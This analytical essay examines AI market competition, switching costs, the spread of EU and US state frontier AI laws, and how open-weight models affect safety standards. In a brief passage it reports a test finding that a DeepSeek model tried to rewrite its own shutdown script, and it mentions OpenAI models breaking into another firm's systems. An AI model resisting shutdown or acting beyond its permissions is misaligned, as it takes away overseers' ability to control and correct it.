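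Competition clearly strengthened the department's position. In the meeting, Hegseth could point to other suppliers, and within about two months the department had contracts with them. Anthropic's standard also fell, since it had given up most of its restrictions before refusing to give up the last two. But the agreements don't prove that Anthropic's rivals lowered their standards for fear of losing business. Their leaders may have agreed with the government about who should set the limits, or feared the treatment Anthropic had received.

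The public reacted differently. In the days after the refusal, Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American App Store. The downloads show interest and probably some approval, but they don't show that people would pay, and the dispute had given Claude a great deal of publicity. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If a refusal like this helps an AI company recruit and keep researchers, that may be worth more to the company than the extra downloads.

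The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. In May The Next Web put the company's value at $900 billion. Anthropic's product was hard to replace, and the company had billions of dollars in revenue from other customers, while its military agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. A start-up that earned most of its income from the military would have found the same two restrictions much harder to keep.

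## How switching costs change the incentive

Customers can put pressure on a careless supplier only if they can practically leave it. A switching cost is what a customer spends or loses by moving from one supplier to another. High switching costs help a supplier keep its customers when it delays a release to finish its safety tests, but also when its models keep failing.

### Competing for customers who will find it hard to leave

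Switching costs arise when a buyer makes an investment, such as learning to use a software package, that it would have to repeat with a new seller, as Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005). Sellers compete hard for new buyers, with introductory offers and prices below cost, because they can charge more once it is hard for buyers to leave. For example, a company may sell its printers at a loss and make its money on the ink.

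In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later high prices. Klemperer doubts that this usually happens. Most models predict that switching costs raise sellers' profits and leave society worse off, although he found little convincing evidence from real markets. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) adds that lock-in makes it harder for customers to change supplier when another becomes more efficient. It would also make it harder for them to change when another becomes safer.

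Buyers could protect themselves with a contract that fixed every future price and quality, but few contracts do. A business that chooses an AI supplier because of the supplier's safety policy usually has no right to the same policy next year. The incentive that leads suppliers to raise prices after lock-in should therefore also lead them to take less care, at least where care costs them money.

### How one business decides whether to leave

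Suppose a business's AI supplier has a better model but wants three more months to test it, while a rival has already released one that is equally good. The better model would earn the business an extra $150,000 a year, so waiting would cost it $37,500. In a separate case, the supplier's model makes errors that will cost the business $120,000 over its planning period, and a rival's model would avoid them.

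| Cost of moving | Three-month delay (costs $37,500) | Repeated errors (cost $120,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Stays | Stays |
| $50,000 | Stays | Leaves |
| $20,000 | Leaves | Leaves |

If moving costs $200,000, the careful supplier keeps the account, but so does a careless one whose failures cost the business up to $200,000. If moving costs $20,000, the business leaves either supplier. The careful supplier may then lose the account for good, because its own model will be no better than the rival's when it comes out and the business will have no reason to pay to move back.

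The longest delay the business will accept is the cost of moving divided by the yearly gain from the rival's model. This is 16 months if moving costs $200,000, four months if it costs $50,000 and about seven weeks if it costs $20,000. A moving cost of $50,000 is the best of the three for safety here, because the business tolerates a short delay but not a serious failure. This holds only when failures cost the customer more than delays do.

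No matter how easy switching was, the business would not leave its supplier over weak safeguards against biological weapons, but it would leave over a delay. For harms to outsiders, easy switching therefore penalizes suppliers that take time to test, but not those that skip the tests.

### Why lock-in makes it more valuable to be first

Switching costs help a supplier keep its existing customers, but they also make a head start in winning new ones more valuable. Suppose an early release wins a supplier 20 business accounts, each worth $50,000 a year in profit. If customers stay for two years on average, the head start is worth $2 million. If they stay for ten years, it's worth $10 million, and the supplier has five times as much to gain from cutting its tests short.

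Choi and colleagues expect AI agents to strengthen this effect, because a user who leaves would lose what the agent has learned about their preferences and habits. They favour policies that reduce the first-mover advantage but warn that governments may have few ways to do so.

Switching costs may affect large and small suppliers differently. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a seller with many locked-in customers keeps its price high and leaves new buyers to smaller rivals. If this also holds for release speed, a large AI supplier should be more willing to delay a release than a newcomer with no existing customers.

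### Consumers leave often

The economists Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026 (Nordqvist, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, 2026). They estimated that 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers were still paying a year later, and found that switching increased around major model releases. If customers left at a steady rate, the average subscriber would make only 8 to 16 monthly payments. Winning a subscriber early is therefore worth much less than winning a business customer that stays for years.

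Card records don't show why people left, and they omit everyone who uses a free version. But CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that paid subscriptions are "getting stickier", according to data from PNC Bank. Both findings could be right if retention is rising from a low level.

Some subscribers stay only because they haven't got round to cancelling. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studied what subscribers in general did when a bank replaced their card and they had to renew actively. Cancellations jumped in those months, and the paper estimated that inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue. Customers who have forgotten they are paying put no pressure on a supplier to be careful or fast.

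Many people use more than one chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of users recruited mainly through online technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two services in the previous six months. Among 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 20% said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, and 44% said they would keep their plan. Most participants used AI every day, so the general public probably switches less.

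The survey also suggests why consumers might switch chatbots. When asked about the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, 22% complained about false information and 15% about refusals and censorship. The 26 Grok users who rated their reasons for choosing it gave its content policy the highest score. Easy switching rewards developers for reducing errors, but also for refusing fewer requests. Users benefit when developers remove mistaken refusals, but developers face the same pressure to loosen filters that stop dangerous requests.

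Being first may create loyalty even where switching is easy. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another service. Habit could explain the gap, or people who look for a second chatbot may be harder to please.

### Developers can switch with one line of code

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single programming interface, so they can change models by editing one line of code. Several suppliers, including Google and DeepSeek, also accept requests in OpenAI's format, which makes it easier to switch suppliers without a marketplace.

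Developers on OpenRouter adopt new models quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the most-used model typically kept first place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

But a new model can succeed without taking customers from rivals. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines usage around three model releases early that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users mainly from Anthropic's previous version, with no obvious fall in the use of competing models. It also remained popular after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost less than half as much per unit of input and scored 73% on a coding test where Claude scored 60%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test missed, a stronger brand or better integration with coding tools. Rebuilding that integration for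 another model would be a switching cost, but a developer who simply prefers Claude could leave as soon as the model got worse.

Studies of prices have the same difficulty. In *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter usage, models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the analysis compares different models, and better models tend to cost more, so it can't separate loyalty from quality. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model and change their prices from day to day, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with slightly more than 10% more use.

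In one study, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, and two models can come from the same supplier, so this looks more like experimentation than an even split between suppliers. Still, a firm that has already tested a second supplier's model can leave the first more easily.

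*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of usage on OpenRouter in January 2026 to 23% in July, as cheap open-weight models spread. Use of the four companies' models still nearly tripled, while total usage rose almost eightfold, so the fall in their share doesn't show that existing work moved to other suppliers. Some work did move, though. The start-up Lindy reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

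All this evidence comes from OpenRouter, which Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate has just under 1% of the market for running language models, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so other businesses probably switch less readily.

### Large firms need weeks

In October 2026 the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application in the previous year. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. In 45% of cases, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

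Most of this work is on the software around the model. Engineers write prompts to suit how one model responds, connect it to the company's tools and build tests for its typical mistakes. A company may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, and must repeat that training if it switches to another model. PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly for this reason.

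Agents add to the cost of switching because they act inside a company's systems. Taboga lists the permissions, login credentials and access rules that a company must set up for them, along with the history they accumulate. Employees also learn which tasks they can leave to a particular agent and which they need to check, and would have to relearn this with a new one.

Three engineers at $4,000 a week each would cost $48,000 over four weeks. At that cost, the business in the earlier example would wait three months for its supplier's new model, but would still switch after $120,000 of errors. Many large firms may therefore be close to the middle row of the table. A firm with dozens of agents would be closer to the top row.

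The survey could overstate the cost of leaving a supplier because, as Marshall describes the question, it covered any replacement of a model, including an upgrade from the same supplier. If upgrading takes three weeks and moving to a rival takes five, only the extra two weeks count as a switching cost. The survey could also understate the cost because its figures omit companies that found a change too difficult to attempt.

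Customers also build more heavily on some suppliers' platforms than on others. Marshall (2026) reports that 69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it their primary one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. These figures come from an August survey that included 75 companies using OpenAI's platform and 45 using Anthropic's, with some using both. A company can drop a secondary platform more easily than its main one, so Anthropic might lose more of these accounts from a delay than OpenAI would.

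### Rules that make it easier to leave

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025. Its rules on switching cover "data processing services", mainly cloud computing and software delivered over the internet. An AI model that runs on a supplier's servers probably fits the definition, although the act doesn't name such models.

Under the act, a supplier can require at most two months' notice from a departing customer and normally has 30 days to complete the move. It must hand over the customer's data, including what the customer generated by using the service, but it can keep its own trade secrets. It can charge the customer no more than its own costs for the switch until January 12, 2027, and cannot charge for switching after that date.

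These rules address only a small part of what large firms spend to switch. If fees and data transfer account for $20,000 of a $200,000 move, and engineers' time for the rest, the act lowers the cost to $180,000 at best. The business in the example would make the same choices as before. Suppliers of basic computing power must also help customers get comparable results from the new service, but this duty doesn't extend to more complex software. The act also doesn't make a rival's model respond to old prompts the same way.

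The GDPR gives consumers the right to receive the personal data they gave a company in a machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, to have it sent directly to a competitor. This right should cover what a person typed into a chatbot, but probably not what the company inferred from those conversations, which may be the most useful part of the chatbot's memory.

Laws that lower switching costs reduce the reward for releasing first, but they also make it easier for a supplier to lose customers while it stops to test. They would help safety most if lawmakers also required every supplier to test, since customers could then leave a careless supplier but couldn't switch to one that had skipped the tests.

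### Which effect is stronger

Consumers can switch easily, so lock-in gives a careful supplier little protection. Suppliers should therefore have a strong reason to fix faults that users notice, and a reason to avoid delays and refusals. The evidence that consumers leave is fairly good because it comes from actual payments, but the evidence on why they leave is weak. Developers who use routing services seem to behave in much the same way, though some of their apparent loyalty may be a real preference for one model.

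When customers are large firms, switching costs probably protect a developer through a delay of several weeks, and often a few months. But competition for new work may matter more while the market is growing so fast. If total use doubles in a year, half of next year's work is not yet tied to any developer, and one that delays a release risks losing that work for a long time. Lock-in should therefore encourage developers to rush now, and protect careful ones more once growth slows. This is mostly an inference from theory, since the only direct evidence on large firms is a few surveys.

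Researchers could use developers' records to test whether switching costs protect careful developers. After a developer delayed or restricted a model, they would compare monthly use by customers that had built agents on its models with use by customers that only sent simple requests. If switching costs protect the developer, the customers with agents should stay while many of the others leave. The same comparison after a serious failure would show how much switching costs protect careless developers.

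An interruption unrelated to safety would be a useful test of the first-mover advantage. Taboga recounts that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions because demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded its computing capacity. A short delay does a developer little harm if most of the people Moonshot turned away signed up once sales reopened, but the fear of releasing late is justified if they had settled with a competitor by then.

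## Whether large markets' AI laws raise standards elsewhere

A law that bound every AI developer would stop careless ones from gaining an advantage, but no government can legislate for the whole world. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI. These laws will raise standards elsewhere only if developers also follow them outside the markets they cover, or if other governments copy them.

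### Bradford's five conditions applied to AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the first full attempt to predict whether EU rules on AI would spread. They tentatively concluded that parts of them would, through both company practice and foreign law. The EU's AI Act was then only a proposal and had no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are what frontier developers sell. Lawmakers added those duties before passing the act in 2024.

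Bradford's first condition, market size, holds. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the leading American developers still sell to them. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, the maximum fine would equal 15% of a year's European revenue, far less than it would lose by leaving.

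Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the five. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the proposal allowed heavy fines but might leave regulators without the staff to detect violations. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models for the European Commission's AI Office has 36 people. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only eight member states had named their national contact point by March 2026, though all were required to do so by August 2025. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another firm's systems.

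Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to regulate AI more strictly than the United States. It has done so for frontier models, since the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, which neither California nor New York can do under its frontier law. The EU has also pulled back in some areas. The Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, although a revised product liability law that covers software applies to products sold after December 9, 2026.

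The fourth condition is that the targets can't move away. Consumers can't, and the act covers imported models, so a developer gains nothing by relocating. But some business buyers can move, as in Siegmann and Anderljung's example of a hedge fund that moves its assets out of the EU when rules make a financial product more expensive. Developers can also release in Europe a few months late, an option that hardly mattered in Bradford's account of food and chemicals.

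### When a company makes two versions

The last condition is that splitting the product by market costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere. Suppose a developer already complies in Europe, and a separate, laxer version for the rest of the world would cost $15 million a year in engineering, testing and paperwork. If applying the European rule everywhere costs an extra $10 million a year, the developer saves $5 million by doing so, and the standard spreads. If it costs an extra $40 million, perhaps because the rule makes the product less attractive outside Europe, the developer saves $25 million by splitting.

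If customers outside Europe would pay $30 million more for the stricter version, the net cost of the rule there falls from $40 million to $10 million, and offering one version everywhere is again cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung think this could happen where buyers see compliance with EU rules as a sign of quality. They add that a few dominant companies may coordinate on one standard so that none is at a disadvantage, as Google and Facebook did when they applied a European code on hate speech worldwide.

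The cost of selling different versions in different markets depends on how early in development the versions must diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late "forking". A rule about a feature allows a late fork. Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe without changing its cars elsewhere. Similarly, a company can notify chatbot users in Paris that they're talking to a machine without showing the notice in Chicago.

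If a law forbids training on some data, a developer that wants to keep using the data elsewhere has to train a second model. When training costs $1 billion and the rule adds $50 million, nobody will train twice. But if the rule made the model noticeably worse, a developer that followed it everywhere could lose customers worldwide to rivals that ignored it, and might prefer to keep the model out of Europe. Rules on training therefore tend either to spread everywhere or to drive the product out of the market, while companies can limit their compliance with rules on features to one market.

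The same reasoning applies to particular safety practices.

| Practice | Can a developer limit it to one market? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | Hardly, since every market uses the same model | Full protection |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, one set of results describes the model everywhere | Better knowledge, but no duty to act on it |
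| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Only by training a second model | Full protection, or no release in the strict market |
| Filtering dangerous requests | Yes, by the user's location | Little, unless customers or other laws demand it |
| Delaying release until tests are finished | Yes | None if the developer releases elsewhere first |

A filter against biological weapons that works only in Europe would not protect even Europeans, because a pathogen released elsewhere can reach them. The EU therefore has good reason to want its safeguards to apply worldwide, but the threat of losing European customers only gives developers a reason to apply them in Europe.

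### Models and features that reached Europe late

Several companies have delayed or restricted AI products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to people in the EU that July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Anthropic's Claude app reached the EU in May 2024, ten months after its American launch. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in Europe about five months later than in America, and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. In 2024 Meta released models that could interpret images, but the licence gave companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use them directly. Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment.

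In all four cases, the company kept its original product for the rest of the world. But none of these cases tests the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which started to apply only in August 2025. The disputes mostly concerned personal data and competition. A company may also blame regulation for a delay it would have needed anyway to translate a product or find enough computing power.

### What the laws require

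The three laws differ most in what a breach costs.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced models | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, with similar thresholds |
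| Main duties for the most advanced models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
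| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million for one violation. In the opening game of the racing models, a head start was worth 30% of the market. A company wouldn't give up such a lead to avoid a $1 million penalty, although a breach could also bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

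Under the EU act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The act's preamble applies the copyright duty wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules abroad. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

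A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter asks them to write a framework, give the AI Office a report on each advanced model by the time it is released, and normally use outside evaluators. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list, so they must show that they comply with the act in some other way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

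Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

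California's law, signed in September 2025, prohibits large developers from breaking their own published frameworks. A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It may not punish employees who report serious dangers. New York's law creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

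As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, a growing number of dangerous models may fall below the American laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, leaving a gap. The EU also has a training threshold, but it can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

### Attempts to override the state laws

California's AI law has the same weakness as its car rules, because Congress can override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republicans tried again that autumn, but dropped the proposal from a defence bill after opposition from state lawmakers, unions, parents and others. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to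 withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered burdensome. The privacy group EPIC has since contested each of these federal moves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's position that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law.

Newer proposals would replace state rules instead of only blocking them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would turn the frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and override state laws for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society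 and labour groups. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said it should not pass without narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers.

The sponsors then revised the draft as the FRONTIER Act. A statement published by Capitol Releases quotes the auditing group AVERI praising the revision's narrower override of state laws and strong audit rules, though an auditing group stands to benefit from compulsory audits. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models.

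None of these bills had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to remain for now, but thinks Congress could produce a federal standard if Democrats control both chambers. Overriding state laws can raise or lower the standard. A federal power to stop a release would be stricter than anything in SB 53, while a ban on state enforcement with nothing in its place would leave developers bound only by their own promises and the EU's rules.

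### How company policies became law

The frameworks these laws require began as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish one. The EU's code and California's law then adopted the same basic form. California's legislature said in SB 53 that publishing frameworks was already the industry's best practice, but that not every developer reported consistently enough to protect the public.

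A law based on leading companies' existing policies is easier to pass, because those companies can't credibly call its requirements impossible. Careful companies also have a reason to support it. Suppose one developer already spends $20 million a year on a safety programme and its rival spends nothing. A law that requires the programme, plus $1 million of paperwork, adds $1 million to the first developer's costs and $21 million to the rival's, which removes the first developer's $20 million disadvantage. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

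This makes voluntary standards harder to reverse than they would be under competition alone. But California's law does more to keep developers from dropping a framework than from weakening it. A developer can weaken a promise, or add a clause that ties its safeguards to what rivals do, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Once breaking a promise has legal consequences, company lawyers may also advise making fewer promises. The EU has more control over content, because the AI Office can decide that a framework doesn't reduce risk enough to satisfy the AI Act.

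California's law and the EU's code both drew on the same company policies, so their similarity is also weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than it looks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on the outline of frontier regulation but disagree on definitions and scope.

South Korea offers better evidence of governments copying the EU. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" uses, a category much like the EU's "high-risk" one. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period before imposing any fines.

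### Did companies change what they do elsewhere?

The largest developers already did much of what these laws require. Anthropic said so when it endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI began labeling AI-made images in early 2024, more than two years before the EU required machine-readable marking.

The publication of safety frameworks has probably spread beyond the markets that require it. The Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, and because companies publish one framework for all their markets, readers everywhere can see it. The institute also found that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause, which shows that publishing a framework guarantees little about a company's conduct.

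Evidence of more careful testing is harder to find. Most of the leading American developers had signed the EU's code by August 2025, but in June 2026 the institute reported that almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. The EU could not impose fines until two months after that report, so companies may have improved since. Some of the law's effects may also not be public. Mistral, for example, signed the code but had published no framework when the institute graded it, though it may have given one to the AI Office in private.

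xAI's response to a scandal over sexualised images is one of the few cases in which outsiders could see a company change its product. In January 2026, after users had made its Grok chatbot undress people in photographs, its sister company X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes anywhere in the world. For generating new images of real people in underwear or swimwear, it promised to block users only where such images were illegal. So xAI applied one restriction everywhere and split the other by location, just as the cost of a late fork would suggest. The worldwide change followed public anger and investigations in several countries, so it isn't clearly an effect of EU law. The EU later banned AI systems that make such images without consent, from December 2, 2026.

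Researchers could test for a Brussels effect by sending the same dangerous requests to a model from Berlin and from Chicago, before and after a European rule takes effect. If refusals rose in both cities, that would fit a Brussels effect, but researchers would still need to rule out a new model or a scandal as the cause. A rise only in Berlin would mean the developer was offering different versions of its product in the two markets.

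### Governments that loosen their rules

Governments have also weakened AI rules to help companies or keep them from leaving. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause much of the AI Act for two years. That November the Commission proposed amending the act and loosening the GDPR, and the amendments to the act became law in July 2026. They delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that products under the EU's machinery law no longer fall directly under the act.

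The same amendments widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and left the duties for frontier models in place. The EU therefore gave way on rules that would have burdened many European companies and kept those that fall mostly on a few American developers. The American government had also objected to the rules that were kept, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code.

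American states have made larger concessions on frontier AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he faulted the bill for focusing on the largest models, but also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has neither requirement.

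New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines by 90% and bring most of the text into line with California's law. New York's stricter bill was weakened to match California's, so large markets don't always raise standards elsewhere.

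Lobbying explains this retreat better than Bradford's theory does. Developers can't escape New York's law by moving their offices, and companies that can't leave a market have more reason to spend money on changing its laws. A political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules, and one of its first targets was a sponsor of the New York bill. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

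### The argument from competition with China

The most common American argument against strict rules is that they would let China take the lead in AI. It has three steps: rules slow American developers, Chinese developers don't face the same rules, and a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a less careful American industry.

Some rules slow developers more than others. If complying with SB 53 took 20 employees at $500,000 a year each, it would cost a developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, too little to decide who leads. A government review that delayed each release by three months could matter if the American lead were only six months, but the developer could still use the model internally to build the next one.

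The claim about Chinese developers is partly right. They must obey the EU's AI Act when they offer models in the EU, but EU regulators would struggle to inspect laboratories in China. China requires developers to register public chatbots and assess their security, but those rules focus heavily on political content and would do less to prevent the catastrophes that American state laws address.

The third step is a political judgement, and even someone who accepts it need not oppose every rule. A company that fears a less careful rival in Shanghai is in the same position as one that fears a rival in San Francisco, and formal models of firms racing to build AI suggest that an agreement both sides can verify would help more than either side giving up its precautions. Uuk reports that Brussels is considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Until there is one, the argument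 is stronger against long delays than against rules that require companies to report incidents or protect their models from theft, since a stolen model would give a Chinese competitor the American lead without the work of developing it.

### Who pays for strict rules

Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller ones. Siegmann and Anderljung cite estimates that the original proposal for the EU AI Act would add 6% to 10%, and perhaps as much as 17%, to the cost of developing a high-risk system. They expected large firms with compliance departments to keep investing in Europe while small ones cut back, which would leave the large firms with more secure profits and less reason to innovate. California's and New York's frontier AI laws create less of this problem because they exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the duties. But a small company can still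 train a dangerous model, so the exemption protects competition but gives up some safety.

Customers lose out when useful products arrive late. If 20 million Europeans would each have gained €5 a month from a new assistant, a five-month delay costs them €500 million. That delay would be worthwhile if it removed a 1% chance of an accident that did more than €50 billion of damage. Nobody has shown that the European delays of 2023 to 2025 prevented anything comparable, and most of them had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A two-week delay to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would cost the same users about €50 million, and would be worthwhile if it removed only a 0.1% chance of the same accident.

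## How open-weight models affect other developers' standards

A law can require a developer to filter dangerous requests on its own servers, but nobody can enforce that filter on copies of the model that other people run themselves. Open-weight releases therefore give closed developers' customers a less restricted alternative, and give those developers an argument for dropping safeguards that anyone can avoid by using a free model. But open-weight releases also let outsiders inspect a model, and they may reduce the reward for releasing first.

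### What a permissive licence gives away

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence. This standard permissive software licence lets anyone use, copy, alter and sell the work for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Some other suppliers add commercial conditions. The Beijing developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model on terms close to MIT's, with one extra clause that applies above a threshold of $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) explains that Alibaba and Moonshot want a share of the revenue when other companies host their largest models. Such terms can influence companies that fear a lawsuit, but they don't influence criminals.

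Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these options as permanent. Users can remove the refusals trained into the model, and the filters on the developer's servers don't come with the download. Releasing a corrected version doesn't change the old copies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate.

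Few people run the largest open-weight models themselves, because the hardware can cost millions of dollars. Most pay a hosting company, which can add its own filters. Concordia AI, which evaluates AI risks, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. But users who dislike one host's filters can switch to another, so hosts have some of the same reasons to be lenient as New York's garages.

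### A cheaper substitute

Britain's AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Customers who stay with Opus 4.6 pay about $9 more per task for other benefits, such as better results on harder work, and that is harder to justify each time a filter blocks a legitimate request.

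Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, writes that frontier developers are under pressure to move fast partly because they need to keep customers from switching to open-weight suppliers.

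Usage has shifted sharply on at least some platforms. By Taboga's figures, the leading American closed models lost more than half their share on OpenRouter in the first half of 2026. In November, Yicai's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026) put weekly use of Chinese models at nine times that of non-Chinese models. These figures measure use, not spending. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much, they would earn 10% less revenue even with nine times the use.

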